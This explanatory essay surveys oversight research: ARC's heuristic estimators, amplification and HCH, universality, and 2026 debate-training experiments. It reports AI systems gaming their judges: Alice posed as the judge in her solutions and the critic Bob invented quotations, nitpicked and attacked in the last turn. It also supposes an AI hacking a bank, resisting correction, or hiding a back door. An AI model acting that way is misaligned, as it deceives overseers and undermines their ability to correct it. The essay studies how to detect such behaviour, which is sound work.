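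Competition can even make the estimate worse. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a sum in which one third of the terms are +2 and two thirds are −1, so the terms average 0. Suppose there are 300 such terms, with a true total of 0. If each debater reveals 50 terms that help its side, the estimate becomes 100 − 50 = 50. After each has revealed 100 terms, it is 100. This happens because the debater arguing for a high estimate has stronger individual arguments, although the other debater has more of them. The estimate returns to 0 only when the debater arguing for a low estimate has revealed all 200 of its terms. In their version, which has infinitely many terms of shrinking size, the estimate grows without limit while the true total stays finite.

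As a remedy, Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest taking account of how someone chose the arguments as well as what they contain. Suppose the judge knows that the debater calculated all 20 digits and proved every one that would raise the estimate. The eleven missing digits must then lie between 0 and 4, and average about 2. Instead of 109.5, the judge can estimate 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, which is close to the true value of 78.

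This works only if the debater calculated every digit. If it looked at only half of them, some of the missing digits could be high, which would make 82 too low. The judge therefore needs to know how well the debater searched for arguments, just as it needed a detection rate to interpret a failed search for bugs. An estimator that makes no assumptions about where its arguments came from can't make this correction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu hope this causes serious problems only for badly behaved quantities, such as sums whose positive and negative parts are both huge.

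### Errors that an estimator can't predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it expects to raise its estimate after hearing the next argument, it should raise the estimate now. Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The rule is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

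In the digit example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. If we ask the estimator to predict its estimate after the second proof, without letting it study that proof, the prediction should also be 90.5. This rule is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. Under a stronger version, none of the estimator's other estimates from the same arguments should help to predict its error.

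The rule compares fixed sets of arguments, so it doesn't solve the problem of selection. When a debater who wants a high number is about to speak, the judge can predict that the estimate will rise. An estimator could follow the rule perfectly and still end at 109.5.

A program could also satisfy the rule trivially, by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a test that doesn't involve the estimator's opinion of itself. Over a known collection of problems, the estimator's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. A judge could check this on solved problems.

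But they found difficulties with this test on both of the problems they tried. For one, they proved that finding a simple (linear) estimator that passes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The other was the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries that must be positive when every entry is positive. An estimator that passed the test sometimes gave a negative answer for such a matrix. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

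### Competing with a sample of the same cost

ARC has since adopted a more practical standard. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC asks whether an estimator can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Averaging a neural network's outputs on *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. The estimator's error should be no larger than that, on average, in roughly the time that *N* runs would take. ARC conjectures that such an estimator exists for every kind of network, provided it is given a suitable explanation of how the particular network works.

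A good explanation can make it possible to estimate a probability with far fewer samples. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of disaster is then 10^-18, so it would take around 10^18 runs to see one by sampling. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

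The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't formally defined. A later overview by one of its researchers, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a mechanistic estimator as one that never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour it has seen. For example, suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, and we find that 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator that began at 50% would count the 1,000 numbers it had checked and keep its estimate of 50% for the rest, so its overall estimate would rise by about two millionths of a percentage point.

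This rule forbids what an experienced expert does. The overview's reason is that training has shaped a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nobody has shaped nature that way. A judge may therefore learn about the world from samples but should examine the model's internal workings. On this view, "most routines like this one turned out to have bugs" is acceptable evidence, and "my hunches have been right before" is not. This distinction is less clear when somebody may have written the program to look safe.

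### The results so far

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the standard on simple neural networks with random weights. Their method is a version of cumulant propagation. It never runs an input through the network, and instead works out from the weights how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. They compared its estimates with near-exact averages from about 17 billion samples. For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions performed as follows:

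| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling at equal computing cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's at the most detailed setting |

The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller. Wu and colleagues also proved that it beats sampling for a related class of networks with a fixed number of layers, provided the layers are wide enough.

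These results give a judge a standard that accounts for how much computation a method uses and that anyone can check on test cases. But the networks had random weights, and an expert debater's skill comes from training. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the result was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one trained layer. The general task is to find the structure that training creates. ARC's overview says that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

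An explanation is harder to trust in a debate than in ARC's plan, because it would come from a party that wants to win. In ARC's plan, a trusted algorithm would write the explanation while monitoring the network's training, and ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify it. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. ARC also considers a version in which the estimator can verify the explanation, but the estimator's time limit is then longer by a factor equal to the size of the network's description, which is at least a billion for a network with a billion parameters.

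### Judging a single hunch

Suppose the debater says that the suspicious routine has a 30% chance of containing a bug. If someone has checked a random sample of the debater's similar claims and found bugs in about 30% of the routines, the judge can reasonably use 30% here too. But that figure describes the group, so the judge can't tell from it whether this routine is typical or whether the debater is being misleading this time.

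With imitative generalisation, the judge can see where the 30% comes from. If it rests on the hypothesis about home-made memory routines, and the opponent shows that this routine comes from a well-tested public library, the judge can reject the figure without questioning the debater's record.

A heuristic argument could give more information about this particular routine, because it would start from the code. For example, the copying step might fail only if a name is too long and an earlier check lets it through, and the debater could estimate the chance of each. The judge could then adopt the figure provisionally, but would have to ask which considerations the debater left out. The comparison with sampling shows that a method of estimation is worth the computation it uses on average, over cases like those in the test, but it doesn't show that any one figure is accurate.

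An expert whose feel for code nobody can put into words can defend its judgement only by its track record. But it can still use a hunch to decide where to look. If it spends the hour on the suspicious routine and finds the forty-byte input, the judge can run the program on that input and doesn't have to trust the hunch. A hunch that the program is safe can't be checked this way, because no single input would confirm it.

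## What core of reasoning does amplification need?

An expert's hunch gives a judge no steps to check. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes a larger version of this problem, in which an AI system proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up a large part of what AI could do for them.

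Amplification avoids this choice only if people can reach the system's conclusions by steps they recognise as sound. The hope is that a fairly small core of such steps will suffice if a large enough team applies them often enough.

### Why a small core might be enough

Computers give some reason for this hope. A machine that can perform just one logical operation, "not both", can carry out any computation if it has enough memory and repeats the operation often enough. People can follow simple instructions too, so a huge team with pencils and paper could work through everything a neural network does, one multiplication at a time.

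But nobody on the team would learn whether to believe the network's answer, because each member would know only that they had multiplied two numbers correctly. The researcher Wei Dai, who has debated amplification with Christiano at length, worried that the people in such a scheme would be "human transistors". A useful core has to let the team judge reasoning as well as carry it out.

Christiano also wants the core to be small for safety. Some messages might make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades them to sabotage the group. Ten copies of that person would all fall for the same argument, so adding copies doesn't help. Christiano proposes that each person see only questions too simple to contain such an attack, and that the group split up anything more complex.

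To measure how complex a question is, Christiano imagines a random process that generates questions. If μ(*Q*) is the probability that it produces the question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*).

A question that turns up once in 100 million tries has a complexity of about 27 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100 million). Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Christiano thought researchers could test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack if they made some deliberate effort to find one. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contain no attacks, but not assuming the same of 10^30 questions (about 100 bits), and was unsure where in between the attacks would begin.

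Splitting a question makes the pieces simpler if each piece could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could help settle both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether an event resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose people split each question into 16 subquestions, and half of random questions are subquestions of others. A subquestion is then simpler than the original if someone who saw only the subquestion would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

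If people can reason their way to everything that matters, some core must exist, because it could contain every question that a person could put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small core is much harder. Christiano estimated that, if amplification works, there is about a 50% chance each that it would use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from people's behaviour.

### What people lose by splitting a question

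A core has to be sufficient as well as safe, and splitting work into small questions makes it harder for people to use what they know. Dai gave the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from thousands of sentences, but can use much of that knowledge only when reading a whole sentence. If no one in the group sees the whole of a French sentence, the translation will be worse. Christiano conceded that after enough splitting, the group might know no French at all and be able to recommend only that someone consult a dictionary.

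Christiano proposed to keep splitting anyway. This would produce an impoverished overseer that could answer perhaps the billion most common questions. It would have to recover the lost abilities by learning from the outside world, including from human experts.

Dai doubted that this would be enough. Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, which means roughly that they try to help their users and keep those users in control. Dai pointed out that being helpful requires working out what a request means, understanding the person who made it, and weighing that person's wishes against each other. People can't fully explain how they do any of this. If the knowledge behind it is as hard to put into words as a translator's, splitting questions will lose it too, and the group will take requests too literally. For example, it might hack into the user's bank when asked to make some money.

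Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence, and that such a system could still be trying to help. The core he hoped for wouldn't start out good at understanding users or noticing ambiguity. It would only need to become more competent as amplification proceeds, without starting to work against its users.

Another commenter asked where the ability comes from if the core can't do these things and amplification only applies the core repeatedly. Christiano answered that the core couldn't solve such problems by itself or after a few rounds of amplification, and would probably have to consult the outside world. It gains only more computation and data.

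That answer is coherent, but it makes amplification depend mostly on what the group learns later. Dai asked what advantage amplification would then have over ordinary machine learning, which can also learn about language and people from outside sources. If the group learns from outside experts, it faces the original problem again. Asking an expert large questions risks manipulating the expert, and asking small ones misses much of what the expert knows.

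Steps that look sound separately can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the group first asks, "What does the user want?" and then asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, answering the second means finding the most effective way to pursue the mistake, which might include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano suggested asking instead what the group should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check the guess. A judge who approved each step by itself could easily miss the difference between the two wordings.

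### Splitting up a sentence

To see whether splitting might work in practice, Dai asked Christiano to split up the task of interpreting a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children, some of whom "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds".

In Christiano's method, people try every way of dividing the sentence in two. For each division, they ask what each part could plausibly mean, and then what the two could plausibly mean together. They answer the questions about each part by dividing it again. They can also ask whether a phrase is an idiom, look for similar phrases in a database, or ask what would follow if a proposed meaning were right.

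The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to divide it first, and about 1.8 billion ways to divide it all the way down to single words. But it contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a model that had learned the answer for each run wouldn't have to solve billions of separate problems.

Dai's main objection was that this method needs a good deal of linguistics. Neural networks had learned to translate well without learning to apply linguistics, and applying it might be harder for them than translating. An amplified system that had to learn the harder skill first would then lag behind a system trained directly on translations. In Dai's similar example from chemistry, a network might learn to predict a property of a molecule from past measurements, while a team that splits up the question might have to simulate quantum mechanics.

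Christiano agreed that learning the subtasks can't be much harder than learning the task itself, and called this a general restriction on amplification. In the chemistry case, the team could use whatever pattern lets the network make its predictions, even if nobody can say why the pattern works, and wouldn't have to simulate the molecule. Sometimes trial and error is the only option. If someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box, for example, even a very clever observer may have to guess what is inside and test the guesses.

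With this reply, Christiano gives up part of the original hope. If the team may use a pattern because it has worked, people will no longer recognise some of the team's steps as sound in themselves. The team needs another reason to trust those steps, and it has to know what else the pattern implies.

### Knowing what the machine knows

An overseer may start out knowing more than the AI system it oversees but lose that advantage once the system finds arguments of its own. *Informed oversight* considers showing the overseer the system's thought processes as well as its actions. The overseer would then have all of the system's information, but would need to understand something about how the system thinks to use it. Similarly, the debater's opponent in the program case has all two million lines of code but may not know what the debater has noticed in them.

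In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when an overseer, *A*, knows enough. The definition compares *A*'s beliefs with those of a computation, *C*. We can easily find out what *A* believes by asking it. But *C* may be a chess program or a neural network that doesn't answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs from what it does.

We can infer what a program believes or knows in several ways. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, we can say it knows the number is prime. Christiano allows any reasonable method, including ones that treat part of a program as having its own beliefs. A method is unreasonable if the hard reasoning happens in the method rather than in the program, for instance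 if it credits a program with every logical consequence of the facts it stores.

The next problem is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. We can't require the better-informed set to be more accurate about everything, because true information can mislead. For example, learning that the two-million-line program has run for a year without crashing should make anyone more confident that it is safe, even if the forty-byte input exists.

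Christiano therefore makes the comparison from the point of view of a third party. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be the two sets of beliefs, so that 𝔼¹[*X*] is the value that the first expects a quantity *X* to have, and let 𝔼 be the beliefs of the third party. From the point of view of 𝔼, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs.

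Suppose *X* is 1 if the program has a memory bug and 0 if it doesn't. A team of people gives a 10% chance of a bug, and a neural network gives 40%. If the team dominates the network from the judge's point of view, a judge who learns both figures should still say 10%. If the judge would move to 15%, the judge thinks the network's estimate reflects something the team hasn't taken into account.

*A* epistemically dominates *C* if this holds for every set of beliefs that a reasonable method could ascribe to *C*. No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation and writes it as *A*[*C*]. The family of overseers is ascription universal if *A*[*C*] epistemically dominates *C* for every computation *C*.

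The overseer should also need only slightly more power than the computation. Christiano hopes that, for some constant *k*, HCH with a budget of *kn* dominates HCH with a budget of *n*. He also hopes that a debate of *n* rounds dominates any fast computation that switches between "there is" and "for all" *n* − 1 times.

These hopes are for ideal procedures that search perfectly. In practice, the debaters or the model would need help, such as sharing a neural network's weights throughout its training. Christiano doesn't think any practical version is plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

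### Who has to trust the overseer?

This definition takes account of how a reasoner reached its answer. Two computations might produce identical estimates, one by doing a lot of work and the other because somebody guessed the right numbers and typed them in. Christiano notes that 𝔼 may trust the first and not the second. Similarly, a judge could trust a debater who searched the program and distrust one who read the comments, even if both say the program is 99% likely to be safe.

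The disadvantage is that whether an overseer is universal depends on who 𝔼 is. An overseer that is universal from someone's point of view has to know every fact that person knows. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he does. The engineers of an AI product might be satisfied that the overseer is well enough informed while the users disagree.

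It also isn't obvious how much protection such trust gives. The definition guarantees only that 𝔼 doesn't expect the computation's tricks to succeed. Suppose the computation designs a computer with a secret back door. Christiano says that a universal overseer will know about the back door if it would really work. But the back door could rely on an assumption that the overseer considers silly, and it could still work if that assumption turned out to be true.

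This guarantee requires 𝔼 to keep trusting the overseer after learning any suitably simple fact about both sets of beliefs. A judge who trusts the team only because nobody has mentioned the network's 40% doesn't meet that requirement.

The difficulty is greater when safety requires people to see only small questions. The impoverished overseer can't know everything that an ordinary person knows, so it could be universal only from an impoverished point of view. A commenter asked why anybody should accept that. Christiano replied that people should be fairly happy to hear that an AI system would seem safe to someone who knew little chemistry. The system might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but most dangers don't depend on chemistry. He also called the problem a sign that the definition was deficient and hoped for one based on justified belief, but noted that philosophers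 have long worked on justification without producing what such a definition would need.

### Recovering what a machine has learned

Christiano tests the idea on computations that search for a program that would have predicted past data well and then use that program on new cases. Modern machine learning works roughly like this. People have some reason to trust the program because it predicted past data well, so a universal overseer can't ignore it.

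In the easiest case, the program reasons by deduction from a list of assumptions, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." HCH can follow each deduction and check how well the assumptions explain the past data. Suppose Bob is a poker player whose eyes twitched in 60 of 100 bluffs and 20 of 100 honest bets. This record is about 30 million times more probable if he twitches at those two rates than if he twitches 40% of the time whether or not he is bluffing. HCH can accept the assumption that he twitches more when bluffing and use those rates on the next hand. If Bob bluffs half the time, a twitch raises the chance that he is bluffing to 75%, and the program would reach the same answer.

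A program that simulates physics is harder to follow. If it models a room atom by atom, and Alice is in the room, it may determine what she is about to say without containing anything labelled "Alice". HCH would have to find a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with people and speech. Christiano hopes this rule isn't much harder to find than the physics was.

The hardest example is a program whose reasoning has no familiar form. It forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* stands for the probability that facts *i* and *j* are both true. The entries have to satisfy constraints. For instance, the probability that two facts are both true can't be 30% if each has a probability of 20%. Of the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from the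 whole table, and uses the first entry as its forecast.

If the forecasts are good, HCH can learn this. But the other entries may also contain useful beliefs, and no row is labeled with the fact it represents. HCH would have to guess the labels and see how much they explain. The right labels would explain both why the table obeys those constraints and why choosing the largest determinant leads to good forecasts. An explanation that treats these as separate coincidences should be less probable. Christiano thinks a careful reasoner could learn to trust the table in this way, but describes the argument as speculative.

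The core has to include some way of learning from a method's success, which is the kind of evidence that debate handles badly. It can't rely on a general proof that the method works, because such a proof might be much longer than the method or much harder to find. Christiano also doubts that every good way of reasoning has an understandable argument in its favour.

Christiano is less worried about AI systems that invent new methods by reasoning. If a system has good grounds to think its new method will work, an overseer that knows everything the system knows will have those grounds too, and can then start on the new method from a better-informed position.

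### The case of Ramanujan

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu illustrates the problem with an anecdote about the mathematician Ramanujan. Someone gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a nested fraction that can go on forever, which solved the whole class of such puzzles. When asked how he had done it, he said that it was simple and that he had known what kind of answer it was as soon as he heard the problem.

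HCH could easily solve the puzzle itself. The condition is equivalent to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so a few people could test all 451 possible values of *n* and find that only 288 works, which gives *x* = 204. The numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706.

Ramanujan knew more than the answer 204. The continued fraction for the square root of 2 gives the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting with the first, solves the puzzle for a street of a different length. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = (577 − 1)/2 = 288 and *x* = 408/2 = 204, and 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses with house 35 as the answer. To match Ramanujan, HCH would have to know that this pattern continues, not just that 204 is right.

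Once someone states the pattern, people can verify it with some algebra. Universality requires more than this, because HCH must know what the reasoner knows even if the reasoner doesn't explain it. Zhu asked whether HCH could do this for an AI theorem prover that reasoned like Ramanujan.

Someone replying to Zhu guessed that HCH would have to learn how and why the prover works, and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only *k* times as many steps as the prover, but the number of steps needed to understand a computation might grow much faster than the number needed to run it. If it grew with the square of that number, HCH would need a trillion steps to understand a prover that takes a million.

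Another commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that Ramanujan's thinking needn't have been wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that can imitate Fields Medal winners should be able to imitate him. This may be true of Ramanujan, but it is less reassuring about a machine whose methods don't derive from human mathematics. The argument also assumes that the people in the tree can use their full talent, although many mathematicians presumably need to see a whole problem before they have an idea.

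A reader of Christiano's later work suggested that an easier target might be enough, where the overseer understands only enough of what a model does to be sure the model isn't doing something harmful. Christiano agreed that the overseer doesn't need to fully understand how the model works, but said it has to know the facts the model knows, whether or not they seem related to harm.

It seems right not to limit the requirement to harmful facts. An overseer that looked only for those would have to recognise them as harmful, and a fact about memory layout may look harmless until someone combines it with a forty-byte input. But the broader requirement leaves the Ramanujan case almost as hard as before, because the prover knows that its theorem is true and HCH has to know it too.

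### Questions that the model can't answer

Even a sound way of splitting questions can produce subquestions that nobody can answer. Barnes and Christiano identified this as the form obfuscated arguments take in amplification. Amplification has no dishonest opponent to create such an argument on purpose, but a person may split a question unhelpfully by accident, or accept an unhelpful split that a model suggests.

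In the earlier example of the program with a crash report, suppose a tree of people splits the program into 1,024 blocks, exactly one of which is faulty. A well-calibrated model that can't find the fault should assign each block a probability of about 99.9% of being safe.

The people now have to combine these answers. If each of them treats a 99.9% chance that a block is safe as certainty, they will conclude that the whole program is safe. If they multiply the probabilities as though the blocks were independent, they will get about a 37% chance that it is safe. The right answer is 0%, and the person at the top of the tree could have given it at the start by reading the crash report.

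The problem arose because the information was about the blocks as a group, but each question covered only one block. Nobody in the tree lied or made an arithmetic mistake. A better core would include ways to pass on what people know about several answers at once, much as the estimator in prover-estimator debate can say that exactly one of its opponent's subclaims is false. It would also need a rule for abandoning a decomposition when the subquestions are no easier to answer than the original question.

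Such rules would stop the tree from contradicting the crash report, but they wouldn't find the faulty block. Without a crash report, the person at the top might have no reason to suspect the model's confident answers. Training makes this worse. The model learns to give whatever answer the tree produces, so an early mistake about how to combine doubtful answers becomes part of the help people rely on in later rounds.

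### Whether debate needs the same core

Debate may need a smaller core than amplification. In amplification, people have to build an answer from the bottom up, so they need reasoning steps that lead all the way to it. A debate judge could instead accept an answer provisionally and reject it if the opponent raises a decisive objection. The judge then needs to recognise a good objection, but doesn't need to know how anyone would find the answer or the objection.

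This works well against a false claim that the program is safe. The opponent presents the forty-byte input, the judge runs the program, and nobody has to split the question into subquestions. It could also help with Ramanujan's formulas. A judge might accept a formula that survives a serious search for counterexamples, without reconstructing how Ramanujan thought of it.

Debate could replace a core of reasoning only if every bad answer had an objection that the opponent could find and the judge could recognise, and good answers could survive objections that merely sound decisive. Obfuscated arguments fail the first condition because they contain flaws that neither debater can find. The second condition still requires some sound reasoning steps, since an honest debater has to show the judge why a bad objection fails. Debate can therefore do without a core that can generate every answer, but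 its judge still needs a reliable way to settle objections.

### Testing whether people can split up thinking

Whether people can split up hard thinking is partly an empirical question. In the late 2010s, the research organisation Ought ran experiments on dividing tasks among people who each saw only part of the problem. It was interested in using this approach both to produce answers, which it called factored cognition, and to judge them, which it called factored evaluation. In factored evaluation, one expert could look for faults in another's answer and point them out to a judge, so the judge didn't have to find them alone.

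Participants in the discussion with Dai hoped this work would show whether impoverished overseers could remain helpful. One commenter, who was fairly optimistic about amplification, said it was time to try it in experiments like Ought's. Dai was much less optimistic but also wanted to see such experiments. The commenter suggested that the experiments' subjects could prepare extensively, for instance by studying a manual of ways small questions can mislead. Such preparation is compatible with small inputs, which limit only what a person sees during the task.

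Another commenter proposed a direct test in which a malicious expert would recommend actions in a simulated environment, some of them meant to deceive or gain influence. A tree of people, none of whom knew the wider context, would have to detect every deceptive recommendation. The reply was that the test would be interesting but nobody currently planned to run it.

Dai doubted that experiments on this scale could settle the main question. If the core starts out poor at understanding users and improves only after a great deal of amplification, a small group of people will see only the poor stage. Researchers would then learn little about the idea from a failure, or about hard tasks from success on an easy one. Christiano expected experiments to be more informative. He thought that even before AI systems were very powerful, experiments could show how people split up complex tasks and where,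 in doing so, they begin to work toward the wrong aim.

Philosophers could also approach the question more conceptually. Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* lists open questions for them, and a commenter proposed adding the assumption, shared by debate and amplification, that people can divide cognitive work into parts. The commenter wanted philosophers to examine whether human reasoning is universal and what part language plays in it, and Dai agreed. Language matters here because the people in the tree can pass on only what they can put into words.

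## What have experiments shown about judges and debaters?

Early experiments mostly tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. According to the review in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the first debates between people didn't help, later ones did, and debates between language models helped mainly when only the debaters could read the text they were arguing about. Several experiments in 2026 instead tested whether rewarding AI systems for winning debates improves their answers.

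### Training against a judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model, Alice, to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It voted eight times on each answer, and Alice's reward was the share of votes for "correct". The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

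When the judge saw only Alice's solution, her reward kept rising while her accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. She had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, she began inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

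In the debate version, Bob read Alice's solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. Bob's reward was the share of votes that Alice didn't get. A single model played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on the correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
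| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, or 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because developers without an answer key could not tell if it had started to fall.

The researchers also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They preferred this to the judge's accuracy, which can be misleading. If 73% of Alice's solutions are right, a judge who approves every solution is right 73% of the time without distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. The correlation fell steadily during training without Bob, but held up for much longer with him.

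Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob could now sway it by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply to Bob, which had made no difference with the stronger judge, now brought her accuracy close to the level she had reached with that judge.

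The debaters' rewards mattered more than their instructions. The researchers told some versions of Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but these versions still learned to nitpick. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote that she was supposed to get the answer wrong, but training soon taught her to ignore the instruction. This was a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead through earlier training might be much harder to correct.

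### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a summary for general readers that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those trials. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

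Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very worried about a critic who lies. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible. They are more worried that the word limit may keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. This would matter a lot for the two-million-line program, where explaining how three distant routines combine to cause a bug could easily take more than 150 words.

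Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller models and easier mathematics. Alice's answers improved, but Bob learned to make harsh, baseless criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, Bob would first agree that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

Alice could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on how much better a correct solution does than a wrong one. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 5%. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 43%. But a correct solution still has a 25-percentage-point advantage, down from 30, so Alice has almost as much reason to get the answer right.

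Developers who want only good answers from Alice might accept this. But the judge ends up rejecting most of the sound solutions it reads, so it clearly fails to recognise good reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. Bob learned to judge accurately whether a solution was right when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

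### Whether the critic needs training

Training two debaters is expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied the effects of training with a cheaper method called best-of-*n* selection. They generated *n* answers and kept the one that the judge scored highest, which changes the answers that come out without changing the model. They generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500.

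From a fixed pool of *N* answers, they could calculate exactly what selection would do. If an answer ranks *r*th from the bottom, the chance that it is the best of *n* random draws (with repeats allowed) is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 answers and ten draws, the judge's favourite is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Applying the same formula to the critiques, but favouring those that most damage the solution, gives a stronger critic.

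The main study used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest increased how often they won but reduced how often they were correct, much as in the DeepMind training. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than letting the solver reason at greater length, so the gains didn't come only from the extra text.

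A critic that only followed its prompt did about as well as one that the researchers optimised to win by selecting its strongest critiques. If this holds generally, the case for training two debaters against each other is much weaker.

However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics who didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-ten selection is weak compared with a long training run, in which Alice has time to find whatever a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's researchers suggest that a trained critic may become useful only once the solver starts to exploit an untrained one. They add that their method could easily miss a small effect, because stronger selection relies on fewer samples and so gives noisier estimates.

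Their critics also had no private space to think, so a critic would often announce several flaws, realise that they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to be suspicious. A debater with limited ability to reason will make some false starts, and a judge who treats each one as a sign of dishonesty will penalise the debater for thinking in front of the judge.

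### How able the judge has to be

A critic is useful only if the judge can use the criticism. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model gives a solution and then defends it without an opponent. They didn't train any models, and their critic was allowed to agree with the solution.

The judges' scores below are macro-F1, the average of separate scores for identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375. The last column gives the score when the judge saw the solution with no critique or defence.

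| Debater and judge | Subject | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
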